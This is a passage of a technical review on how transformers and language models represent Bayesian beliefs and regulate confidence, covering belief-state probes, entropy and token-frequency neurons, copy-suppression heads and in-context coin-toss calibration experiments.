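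The hidden Markov task avoids this problem because entropy differs between sequences at the same position. Mamba, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and has no attention, forecast well on this task, with an entropy error of 0.024 bits. Yet a linear probe on its last layer explained only 40% of the variation in the correct entropy. Beliefs of 90–10 and 10–90 have the same entropy, while the 50–50 belief halfway between them has a higher one, a pattern that no linear function of the belief can reproduce. A linear probe for entropy can therefore fail even when the network represents the belief accurately.

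### Why accuracy fell on longer sequences

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a hidden Markov network with no attention in its top two layers. It did fairly well on sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training, and badly on longer ones. The table gives the entropy errors in bits.

| Network | 20 symbols | 30 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.0288 |
| No attention in the top two layers | 0.0016 | 0.555 | 1.79 |

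The highest possible entropy for five symbols is 2.32 bits, so an error of 1.79 means the network's confidence was almost unrelated to the evidence. The researchers infer that late attention keeps the belief stable over many updates.

This is better evidence than a probe because it measures the effect of changing the network. But the paper describes learned position embeddings, and training on 20 symbols would leave the embeddings for later positions untrained. Late attention may mainly keep those untrained embeddings from distorting the forecast. Repeating the test with position encodings that extend to longer sequences would show whether updating itself fails.

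In another of their tests, renaming the hidden states left the accuracy unchanged. This adds little evidence, because a renamed model is exactly as likely under the training distribution as the original, so any network that handles new models well should pass.

### Beliefs as points in space

A posterior over three hidden states is a set of three probabilities that sum to one, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, asked whether a transformer's activations contain a copy of that triangle. They trained on hidden Markov sources whose tables never changed, so the network had to learn the tables from training data and infer only the state from context.

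One simple example source repeats a fixed cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. Its three states, Zero, One and Random, are named after the token that comes next. An observer who joins at an unknown point can reach the following beliefs.

| Tokens seen | Zero | One | Random | Chance of 1 next | Uncertainty about the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% | 1.58 bits |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 50% | 1 bit |
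| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0 bits |

All three forecasts have the same entropy. After 0 then 1, the observer knows the state exactly, and the next token is random. After 1 then 0, the observer doesn't know the state, but would be certain of the next token if it did. To predict later tokens well, a network has to distinguish these cases, even though its forecast for the next token is the same in both.

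For a source with three hidden states and three symbols, the correct beliefs about the current state form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers of the final residual stream to the three state probabilities, and its outputs formed the same fractal. When they fitted the map to only 20% of the data, the fractal still appeared in the other 80%. When they instead paired contexts with the wrong beliefs, the map put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone didn't produce it.

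Another source produced two random bits followed by a third that was 1 only if they differed. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about this source's state, many of which give the same next-token forecast. The activations of all layers together contained the full geometry of these beliefs, but no single layer did. The last layer can drop distinctions that don't affect the next token. Distances between the combined activations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-token forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31).

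These controls are good evidence that the beliefs are decodable. A transformer doesn't strictly need to represent them linearly, since one built by hand solves the two-bit problem perfectly without doing so. Shai and colleagues state that they did not test whether their networks use the geometry to update beliefs.

### What a probe finds in a task mixture

A task mixture is a source of the same kind, but its hidden state, the task, never changes. The belief is then the posterior over the D stored tasks. According to Cagnetta and Christensen, later work by Ray and colleagues (2026) found a "telescopic" geometry for mixtures, which becomes sparser along the context. That would fit a posterior that concentrates on fewer tasks as the context grows.

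For urns, a successful probe can be misleading. If n(a) is the number of balls of colour a, the log odds between urns d and e are

Σ n(a) × log [p_d(a) / p_e(a)], summed over the colours a

The log odds between two urns are a linear function of the colour counts. A linear probe could therefore recover them from a network that held only the counts, even for urns that never appeared in training, so decoding log odds gives no evidence that the network has stored the urns. The posterior probabilities are exponential functions of the counts, as Cagnetta and Christensen note, so decoding them linearly would be more convincing evidence.

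But a linear copy of the posterior over D urns takes D − 1 dimensions. A 64-dimensional residual stream can't hold one for 512 urns, but it can easily hold 32 colour counts, which determine all 512 probabilities. Shai and colleagues expect networks to compress the posterior in such cases, but it isn't known what information they would keep.

### Does the forecast depend on the decoded belief?

Gibson and colleagues swapped task vectors, and Yan and colleagues removed subspaces. Both interventions changed the forecasts, so those networks use the information. But the interventions replace or delete a belief, so they don't test whether the network responds correctly to a partial change in certainty.

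The earlier example with a forward and a backward chain shows how such a test would work. There the task vector needed only one number, which stood for odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the forward chain. Halving that number halves the log odds, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the forecast for Y after X should fall from 56% to 50%. A network that only identified the likelier chain would not change its forecast.

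The nearest published test used Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), Agarwal, Dalal and Misra found a direction in the model's activations related to entropy and shifted the activations along it. A shift of one standard deviation slightly improved the correlation between the model's entropy and the Bayesian curve, while equal shifts along random directions did almost nothing. The direction therefore has some effect on confidence, but the effect was small, and a better correlation doesn't show that the entropy changed by the right amount.

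### Where the strength of the prior could be

Feder and Urbanke divide the Bayesian forecast into two steps:

forecast = F(S(context))

S extracts the relevant statistics, such as the number of heads and tails, and F turns them into probabilities. They propose that attention selects the relevant positions and gathers the counts, and that the MLPs learn F, which would put the prior in the MLPs. Two networks could both count 11 heads and 9 tails but forecast 76% and 55% because they had learned different versions of F for different priors.

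They present this as a hypothesis, supported by where the networks made their errors. The correct forecast stays close to the prior when there is very little context and nearly equals the observed frequencies when there is a lot, so F should be hardest to learn in between. The gap between the networks and the Bayesian predictor did peak at intermediate lengths in several experiments, for example at 256 tokens when the network had to discover hidden pairs. But this prediction doesn't depend on the prior being in the MLPs, since F would be just as hard to learn anywhere in the network.

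For Markov chains, the start marker studied by D'Angelo and colleagues can supply the prior without an MLP. If the marker gets αV times the attention weight of one matching position, the forecast is (m + α)/(n + αV), where the pseudo-count α is the number of imaginary observations of each symbol. The marker's attention score alone then sets the strength of the prior.

When partial matches replace the marker, the strength of the prior depends on context length, because partial matches keep accumulating. D'Angelo and colleagues derive an approximate correction, which sets how much each matching symbol should multiply a position's weight. With five symbols, each depending on the previous two, and a pseudo-count of one, the factor should be about 8 in a context of 64 tokens and about 85 at 1,024 tokens.

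They also trained networks on related chains, in which contexts that share their most recent symbol tend to have similar continuations. Even with a start marker, attention now spread to partial matches, with more weight on matches to the recent symbol than on matches to the older one. A hand-built network with two trainable numbers, one for each kind of match, predicted as well as the fully trained ones. For these chains, at least part of the prior is in the attention weights, which contradicts a strict reading of Feder and Urbanke's division.

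An ordinary transformer probably needs both attention and an MLP to output the smoothed probabilities. Attention can compute them, but the final softmax needs their logarithms as input, and an MLP can make that conversion. The MLP can also override the pseudo-count. If the marker has c times the weight of a match, its share of attention after n matches is c/(c + n). Feder and Urbanke point out that the network can recover n from this share. An MLP could then use n to undo the smoothing and apply a different prior, so measuring the attention to the marker isn't enough to determine how strong the prior is.

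Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, found a simpler arrangement in Mamba. A single layer learned the same smoothing rule almost exactly. Two-layer transformers matched it less closely, and one-layer transformers failed. In a simplified version of Mamba, the score for each symbol is the sum of two parts:

score = (count of that symbol after the current one) + α

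The network then divides the scores by their total. The count comes from a running memory of all transitions, and α comes from vectors that don't depend on the counts. Bondaschi and colleagues checked that the trained weights had this structure. Scaling up the vectors that produce α should therefore strengthen the prior directly. This would not work in a network that ends with a softmax, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a softmax's output.

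Mamba also has a component that sets the weight of past observations. At each token, it multiplies the memory by a factor between 0 and 1 before the new observation is added. On ordinary Markov chains the factor stayed close to 1, which preserves the earlier counts. The researchers then added a special token after which the chain's probabilities changed, and the factor fell to 0 at that token and stayed at 1 elsewhere. In this case the architecture's equations establish what the component does, and the measurements show that training gave it values that suit the task.

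### Has anyone changed the pseudo-count?

None of these studies intervened on a trained network to change its effective pseudo-count. D'Angelo and colleagues set the pseudo-count by hand in a network they built and showed that trained networks had similar attention patterns. Bondaschi and colleagues read it from trained weights.

Adding a constant to the start marker's attention score multiplies its weight, so by the marker's formula, adding log 2, or 0.69, in such an experiment should double α. The table applies this to a three-symbol chain when both of two earlier moves led to Z and when 90 of 100 did.

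| Change to the marker's score | α | Forecast for Z, 2 of 2 | Forecast for Z, 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker removed | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| −0.69 | 0.5 | 71% | 89% |
| None | 1 | 60% | 88% |
| +0.69 | 2 | 50% | 87% |

If a trained network's results matched both columns, its attention to the marker would control the strength of its prior. If its forecasts did not change, a later MLP would be compensating. Large changes in the second column would suggest a general effect on confidence.

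Researchers already make this kind of change in language models for other purposes. Many heads in these models give most of their attention to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. *BOS Summary* (2026) lists methods that raise or lower this attention without retraining, including ZeroTuning, which adjusts it separately for each head. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that removing the start token also removes the sink if the model always had that token in training. It explains the sink as a way to stop attention from mixing too much information between positions. Heavy attention to a start token may therefore have nothing to do with a prior, so the test is better run on the small Markov-chain networks, where the correct pseudo-count is known.

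## Do the neurons that adjust confidence in language models weigh prior against context?

Researchers have found components in pretrained language models that raise or lower confidence, and have measured their effects by switching them off. These experiments can show that a component makes predictions less confident, but not that it gives prior knowledge the right weight, because the correct probabilities for ordinary text are unknown.

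### Entropy neurons

Each neuron in an MLP multiplies a fixed vector of output weights by its activation, a single number, and adds the result to the residual stream. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found a neuron in the last layer of a medium-sized GPT-2 whose output weights were the 15th largest in the model. Yet its direct effect on the token scores was the most uniform of any neuron, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the model's probabilities. Training penalises large weights, so these should have shrunk if they had no effect.

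They explained the puzzle with LayerNorm, the final normalisation step. Before the output matrix computes the scores, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A neuron can therefore shrink all the scores together by lengthening the vector in a direction that directly contributes almost nothing to them.

Suppose the vector has length 3, all in directions that affect the scores, and the scores of three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. An entropy neuron adds a component of length 4 at right angles to the rest, which makes the total length 5. Normalisation then shrinks the vector back to its standard length of 3, which reduces the scores to three-fifths of what they were, or 1.2, 0.6 and 0. The top token's probability falls from 67% to 54%, but the ranking stays the same. Raising a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its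 output is, has the same effect.

When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at higher values, the forecast spread out but the rank of the correct token hardly changed. A neuron one layer earlier wrote in nearly the opposite direction and made forecasts more confident. Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that forcing an activation to a high value doesn't show that the model uses the neuron this way. In some cases, a higher activation lowered the entropy.

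Stolfo, Wu and colleagues therefore studied the neurons' natural activity in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, then repeated the test with LayerNorm's divisor frozen. Freezing the divisor removed much of the effect on loss for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons.

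They also found that GPT-2 Small's entropy neurons write almost entirely into about a dozen directions that have almost no effect on the output scores. The model's output matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, so its dimensions don't require it to have such directions. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. One possible reason is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. A version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had more pronounced low-effect directions than one trained without it.

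One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small acts as a hedge, slightly raising the loss when the model is right and preventing very large losses when it is confidently wrong. Its activity also depends on copying. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens of text, then repeated them. On the second pass, induction heads can copy the continuation, so the model's confidence rises. When they stopped the neuron's activation from exceeding its first-pass average, the remaining entropy fell by up to 70%. Disabling three induction heads brought the neuron's activity close to its first-pass level. However, limiting two other entropy neurons in the same way slightly raised the entropy.

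*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) found the same connection when models answer questions from supplied documents. In three models, disabling the five strongest induction heads typically reduced entropy-neuron activity, and disabling entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the models' predictions. But disabling the induction heads raised entropy overall. These heads therefore increase confidence directly and reduce it indirectly through entropy neurons, and the direct effect is larger.

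A Bayesian forecaster would also hedge after a short repetition, since a few matching tokens are weak evidence that the match will continue. It would hedge less as the repetition went on. Neither study could check whether the neurons lower the model's confidence by the right amount.

### How much of a model's confidence do entropy neurons explain?

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, confirmed the mechanism by removing it from GPT-2 models. They replaced LayerNorm's changing divisor with a constant, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the models to compensate. Disabling the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect after the replacement.

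The altered model was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose to 0.034, probably from 0.019. (The paper gives the original gap as 0.0019, which is outside the reported confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues think the increase is too large for entropy neurons alone to explain, and suggest that other parts of the network may also have become worse at handling uncertainty.

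Confidence changes before the last layer too. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) applied Phi-2's output matrix after every layer while the model answered multiple-choice humanities questions. Accuracy levelled off at layer 26, but calibration error kept rising until layer 28 and then fell until layer 31, so several layers adjusted the confidence of answers that were already mostly settled. However, training fitted the output matrix to the last layer, so applying it to earlier layers could itself make their confidence look wrong.

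Entropy neurons also don't seem to account for the change in confidence when developers turn a base model into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds mostly the same entropy neurons before and after this training, with very similar weights. This rules out a change in the neurons' own output, but earlier layers could still activate them more or less often.

### Token-frequency neurons

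When a forecaster knows little about the context, a sensible fallback is how common each token is in general. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia-410M's forecasts do move closer to these overall frequencies as they become less confident. They then found neurons in the last layer that control part of this movement. If f is a token's overall frequency, such a neuron makes roughly the following change:

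new score = old score + b × log f

new probability ∝ old probability × f^b

The number b depends on the neuron's activation and can be positive or negative. To isolate this effect, the researchers disabled each neuron twice, the second time holding the scores constant along the log-frequency direction. For the neurons they selected, disabling had a much smaller effect on loss the second time.

The sign of b can be misleading. One neuron in Pythia-410M moves forecasts towards the overall token frequencies by making common tokens less likely. It can do this because the model gives common tokens too much probability on average. If a token makes up 5% of all text and the model forecasts it at 8%, lowering its score brings the forecast closer to 5%.

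The relative effect of the two kinds of neuron varies by model. In Pythia-1B, token-frequency neurons and entropy neurons changed the output's distance from the overall token frequencies by similar amounts. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons changed it much more than token-frequency neurons did.

*Emergent Specialization* (2025) used a similar ablation method to study rare words. During training, a small group of neurons came to have an unusually large effect on the loss for these words. Some made rare words more likely, and others made them less likely. This is further evidence that some neurons specialise by token frequency, but it doesn't show that they respond to how much evidence a context contains.

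### Heads that suppress copying

A copy-suppression head lowers the score of one particular token. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes such a head, L10H7, in GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because that word is already in the context. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score as the next token, which makes "war" more likely.

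The head's weights support this. For 96% of the vocabulary, predicting a token makes the head attend most strongly to that same token in the context. For 85%, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose scores fall most. McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect, meaning that the model's predictions changed 76.9% less than when they removed the head's direct effect entirely. They did not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

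Most attention heads in GPT-2 Small lower the entropy of the model's prediction, but L10H7 raises it. McDougall and colleagues' measurements show that the head also reduces overconfidence, although they write in one sentence that removing it makes the model underconfident, which would imply the opposite. They considered three explanations for why such heads form. The heads may reduce overconfidence in general, or they may correct the crude copying that other heads learn early. They may also offset a tendency to repeat the current token, which arises because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to score them. This third explanation could not account for the weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

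*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), a study of models during training, gives some support to the idea that these heads correct crude copying. It tested models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer should be Mary. Early in training, Pythia-160M preferred the correct name in 32% of cases, worse than guessing, even though its general predictions were improving. Replacing the output of certain copying heads with an average reduced the preference for the repeated name. At that stage, the head that later suppresses this name gave it less than 1% of its attention. In three models, transplanting the fully trained version of this head into the early model produced 35–68% of the eventual improvement.

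Copying therefore came before suppression, as that idea predicts. However, the Pythia head has a different role from L10H7. On such sentences, L10H7 mostly suppresses the correct name, because GPT-2's copying heads predict it.

Copy suppression doesn't always correct an earlier component. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a suppressing head in a small transformer that sorts lists. This head runs in parallel with the copying head, so it can't receive the copying head's output. It still slightly adjusts the copying head's effect, so suppression can also come from a fixed split of roles between heads.

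### Rescaling a forecast and averaging it with a prior

Entropy neurons make forecasts less extreme, as a prior does when evidence is scarce. The following comparison is based on the formulas, not on experiments.

Suppose we draw 6 balls of colour A, 3 of B and 1 of C from an urn. A Bayesian forecaster with a Dirichlet prior worth ten imaginary balls adds those ten to the observed counts. A uniform prior divides the ten equally among the colours. A skewed prior might assign 1 to A, 7 to B and 2 to C, because B is usually the most common colour.

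| Forecast | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed shares | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Average with the uniform prior | 46.7% | 31.7% | 21.7% |
| Log shares multiplied by 0.48 | 46.7% | 33.5% | 19.8% |
| Average with the skewed prior | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| Log shares multiplied by 0.63, plus 0.41 × log prior share | 35% | 50% | 15% |

The uniform prior adds the same amount to every count, so it never changes their order. An entropy neuron could approximate its effect fairly well, but the neuron's multiplier would have to change with the amount of evidence. After 100 balls in the same proportions, the right multiplier would be about 0.90 instead of 0.48.

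The skewed prior puts B ahead of A. Multiplying every score by the same positive number can't do this, because scores of 2, 1 and 0 stay in that order when they shrink to, say, 1.2, 0.6 and 0. Changing the order requires a component that treats tokens differently, such as a token-frequency neuron. The last row of the table combines rescaling with a frequency adjustment and reproduces the Bayesian forecast exactly. Two adjustable numbers are enough to do this for three colours, but they generally give only an approximation for 50,000 tokens.

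An entropy neuron could shrink a forecast towards a skewed distribution in GPT-2, because the final LayerNorm adds a learned constant vector after dividing, which fixes part of every token's score. As the neuron shrinks the rest of the score, the forecast moves towards the one that the fixed part would give alone. If the fixed part's forecast resembles token frequencies, the neuron would help to apply a skewed prior. This might explain why entropy neurons had such a large effect on the distance from token frequencies in GPT-2 Small. Llama models have no such constant in their normalisation.

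Neither kind of neuron can easily switch the network between memorizing and generalizing. In the earlier Markov-chain example, the memorizing predictor gave its highest probability, 56%, to Y, and the generalizing predictor gave its highest, 60%, to Z, so rescaling one forecast cannot produce the other. A frequency adjustment wouldn't help either, because both stored chains produce all three symbols equally often. The network would need information about which chain produced the context.

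### Does disabling entropy neurons make models copy more?

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether entropy neurons affect the choice between stored knowledge and context. They first had each model complete a fact, such as "Paris is the capital of". They then put a false statement of the fact before the same words: "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". For each fact, they used three false answers to which the model gave very low probability. They sorted the new responses into context answers (Italy), stored answers (France) and answers that matched neither.

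They tested GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In the last layer of each, they selected neurons that had little direct effect on the scores and wrote mostly into the low-effect directions. They did not require the neurons to have large weights, because such neurons had relatively small weights in Llama-3. They selected roughly 6 to 14 neurons per model, at most 0.2% of the layer.

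The researchers replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average over the prompts and checked which answers changed category. As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of the same number of other neurons. Only 0.1–1.0% of answers changed category when the selected neurons were replaced. This was more than with 98–99% of the random sets in GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3, and with 91–92.5% in Mistral and Pythia.

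The direction of the changes matters more for the claim. The table gives the share of answers in each starting category that switched to the context answer, with the average for random neurons in brackets.

| Model | From neither to context | From stored to context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
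| Mistral-7B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from context, but their results give limited support to the idea that these neurons protect stored facts from false context. Some of the models' answers matched neither the stored answer nor the context. In four of the five models, disabling entropy neurons turned more of these answers into copies from the context than disabling random neurons did. Disabling entropy neurons also caused clearly more switches from the stored answer to the context answer in Mistral, and slightly more in Phi-1.5. In the other three models, disabling random neurons caused more of these switches.

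The categories may hide some evidence that these neurons weigh prior against context. When a prompt falsely placed the capital of Harney County in Taiwan, Llama-3 answered "Burns". This counted as "neither" because the model's answer without the false statement was "Oregon". But Burns is the county seat, so the model was probably still using stored knowledge. Changing such an answer to "Taiwan" would therefore be a switch from memory to context.

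The size of the effect also depends heavily on the value that replaces the activations:

- With a value three standard deviations above the average, 99.5% of Llama-3's answers changed category, compared with 0.5% for the average itself.
- With the most common activation value, 93.8% of GPT-2's answers changed, compared with 0.3%.
- With that same value, Llama-3's entropy neurons had more effect than only 60.5% of the random sets.

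The replacement changed almost every answer, which suggests that it disrupted the models generally. The researchers report only the total number of changes for these alternative values, so the results don't show whether the models copied more or less.

The switches are also hard to attribute to entropy. The models always output their most probable token, so an answer could change only if the order of the candidates changed. In Llama-3, rescaling alone cannot change that order. The switches there must come from the neurons' small direct effects on individual scores, which could reorder candidates with similar scores. The experiment is therefore evidence about these neurons, but not about their main mechanism. A better test would measure how the probability of the copied word changes, with and without freezing the divisor in the final normalisation.

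### How to test this on task mixtures

No published study seems to have looked for entropy neurons or token-frequency neurons in transformers trained on mixtures of synthetic tasks. The list-sorting transformer is the nearest case, but sorting has one correct answer and no prior to weigh against context.

Small networks can have entropy neurons. With 8 colours and a residual stream of 64 numbers, the output matrix has only 8 rows, so at least 56 directions cannot directly affect the scores. If the network ends with a normalisation step, a neuron can lower confidence by writing into those directions.

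An experiment could train one network on urns from a uniform source and another on urns from a source in which the same colour is usually common. If every sequence used a new urn, the correct forecast would be known exactly for both networks. Researchers would look for neurons with large weights in the ineffective directions, and for neurons that change scores in proportion to the log of each colour's average frequency. If the argument above is right, the second kind should matter mainly in the network trained on the skewed source.

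They would then set each neuron's activation to several values, using contexts of 10, 100 and 1,000 balls, because replacing it only with its average could miss a neuron that contributes a constant amount. For each setting, they would find the number of imaginary balls that best reproduces the network's forecasts. This number should change by the same factor at every context length if the neuron controls the strength of the prior, but grow with the context if the neuron only rescales the scores by a fixed factor. For the proportions in the urn example, multiplying the scores by 0.90 has about the same effect as one imaginary ball after 10 real ones, or ten after 100.

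A further test would use a network trained on a fixed set of tasks, at a task diversity where its forecasts lie between those of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The most useful contexts are those where the two predictors rank the next symbols differently. If changing an entropy neuron switched the network's top choice from one predictor's to the other's, the neuron would be doing more than rescaling the scores. Repeating the test with the normalisation's divisor frozen would show whether the extra effect comes from the neuron's direct contribution to the scores.

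## Do large language models adjust their confidence to the evidence in a prompt?

A language model's prior comes from all the text it was trained on, and nobody can write that prior down. So even a perfectly Bayesian model could look wrong to an experimenter who assumes a different prior. Researchers reduce this problem by putting coin tosses and similar data into prompts. They then know how the data was generated and can measure how the model's forecast changes as evidence accumulates.

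### Coin tosses in a prompt

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-2. They first gave the models 50 wordings of an unfinished sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt hardly helped the base models, which are trained only to predict text. These models mostly gave heads a probability of 60–80% whatever the stated bias. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, did somewhat better, especially for coins that always land the same way.

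Including actual tosses in the prompt had more effect. Three tosses brought the forecasts clearly closer to the true bias, and more tosses brought them closer still, although some error remained after 100.

To examine the updating itself, the researchers used sequences of 100 tosses in which the chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. They fitted each model's forecasts with a Bayesian rule whose counts fade:

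heads count = δ × old heads count + 1 if the toss is heads

tails count = δ × old tails count + 1 if the toss is tails

forecast of heads = heads count / (heads count + tails count)

With δ = 1, this is exact updating for a coin that never changes. With a smaller δ, the sum of the two counts cannot exceed 1/(1 − δ) in the long run, which limits how much evidence the forecast can reflect.

| Model | Fitted δ | Long-run evidence, in tosses |
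|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

After 100 tosses of an unchanging coin, one more toss should move the forecast about 1% of the way towards its outcome. Under the fitted rules, it moves Llama-3.1-8B's forecast 12% of the way and the instruction-tuned version's 53%. The discount on older tosses is slight only for the models at the top of the table, though Gupta and colleagues call it slight and blame most of the models' errors on poor priors. They also suggest that instruction tuning increases the discount. It does so in Llama and Gemma but reduces it in Mistral.

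Some forgetting was reasonable in this test because the coin changed. The fitted values don't show that the models would forget as quickly if the coin stayed the same. In a related test, Llama-3.1-8B's total attention to a block of tosses was unrelated to the quality of its forecast, so attention totals are a poor measure of how much weight the evidence gets.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on coins with a fixed bias. Each model received 100 tosses one at a time and made a prediction after each. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models stayed too close to 50%, and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. Counting correct guesses would not reveal the larger models' error, since forecasts of 75% and 95% heads both favour heads.

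The wording of the question may explain part of the overshoot. A model asked to predict the next flip will be right most often if it always picks the likelier side. Its probability for the answer "heads" may then reflect which answer is best rather than how often the coin lands heads. The smaller models' forecasts could also change visibly when all the tosses arrived in a single message.

### Examples as evidence, steering as a change of prior

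In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) moved from coins to questions in ordinary language. Their prompts contained up to 128 yes-or-no questions with the answers that a persona, such as a narcissist, would give. They measured the probability that the model would answer the next question as that persona would.

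They also changed the model's internal state by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations in one layer. To obtain the vector, they subtracted the average activations for one set of prompts from those for a contrasting set. They then multiplied it by a strength m, which could be negative. For t examples in the prompt, their formula is

log odds of the persona = b + a × m + γ t^(1−α)

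Here b is the starting log odds and a measures the effect of steering. The last term, the evidence from the examples, follows the same power law that Wurgaft and colleagues used for training, with examples in place of training sequences. If every example were independent evidence of equal strength, α would be zero. A positive α means later examples add less evidence.

If b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 1/2, the persona becomes the more likely source of the next answer after 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers this to 16 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64.

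The researchers fitted the four constants to Llama-3.1-8B's average behaviour. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas. The predicted and measured crossing points had a correlation of 0.97.

A smooth S-shaped curve is easy to fit, so the high correlations alone are only weak evidence for Bayes' rule. Stronger evidence is that one steering term worked at all context lengths, as a change in prior odds should. A preference for the word "yes" can't explain the result, because the persona's answer to half of the questions was "no".

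Bigelow and colleagues estimated b from the forecasts they wanted to explain, so the fit doesn't show that the model's confidence was correct. The fit also describes average behavior, which can hide errors in opposite directions on individual prompts. Steering worked only in one or a few layers and within a limited range of strengths, and it had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini.

### A calibration gap of about 55 times

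Dalal and colleagues tested five commercial language models on telling involutions from arbitrary bijections. The models' entropy generally fell as evidence accumulated, and their implied class probabilities moved in the right direction. Their average entropy errors ranged from 0.55 bits for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.07 bits for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's error was 0.60 bits, about 55 times the 0.011 bits of the small transformer trained on the same task.

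This ratio is only a rough guide. OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so the researchers spread the remaining probability evenly over the other answers. For Claude and Gemini, they estimated the whole distribution from 20 sampled answers. When a forecast is uniform over 16 answers, the entropy estimated from 20 samples is about 0.6 bits too low on average. Sampling alone can therefore produce an error as large as Claude's, but not one as large as Gemini's 0.95 bits.

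The prompt also left out the prior, which was that half of the test functions were involutions. It specified that the function was a bijection, but only about one in ten million bijections on 16 symbols is an involution of the kind tested. A language model that started with a low probability for involutions could therefore update correctly and still be far from the reference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by fixing the prior from outside before comparing a model's beliefs with the Bayesian ones.

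The results also depended on how the model was asked. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, 9% of its answers were correct, compared with 6.25% for guessing. But its next-token probabilities put 98.7% on the correct answer where the evidence was strongest. The comparison used a single prompt template.

### Why a Bayesian forecast must not drift

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that doesn't require knowing the prior. As in the sampling method of Aswadi and colleagues, the model continues the context with tosses drawn from its own forecasts. If the model is Bayesian, its forecast averaged over many such continuations must equal its original forecast, which is called the martingale property.

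In the earlier coin example, one more toss moved a forecast of 75% to either 80% or 60%, but the average stayed at 75%. A toss sampled from the forecaster's own predictions gives no information about the coin. The average stays the same for any prior under which the order of tosses doesn't matter. It equals the probability that the second future toss is heads, which is then the same as the probability for the first. A forecaster who expected to become more confident of heads after inventing some tosses should already be more confident.

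The property matters when people use a model to fill in missing data. Falck and colleagues describe a clinical trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a model's forecast drifts as it generates the missing results, the conclusion depends on how many results it has generated.

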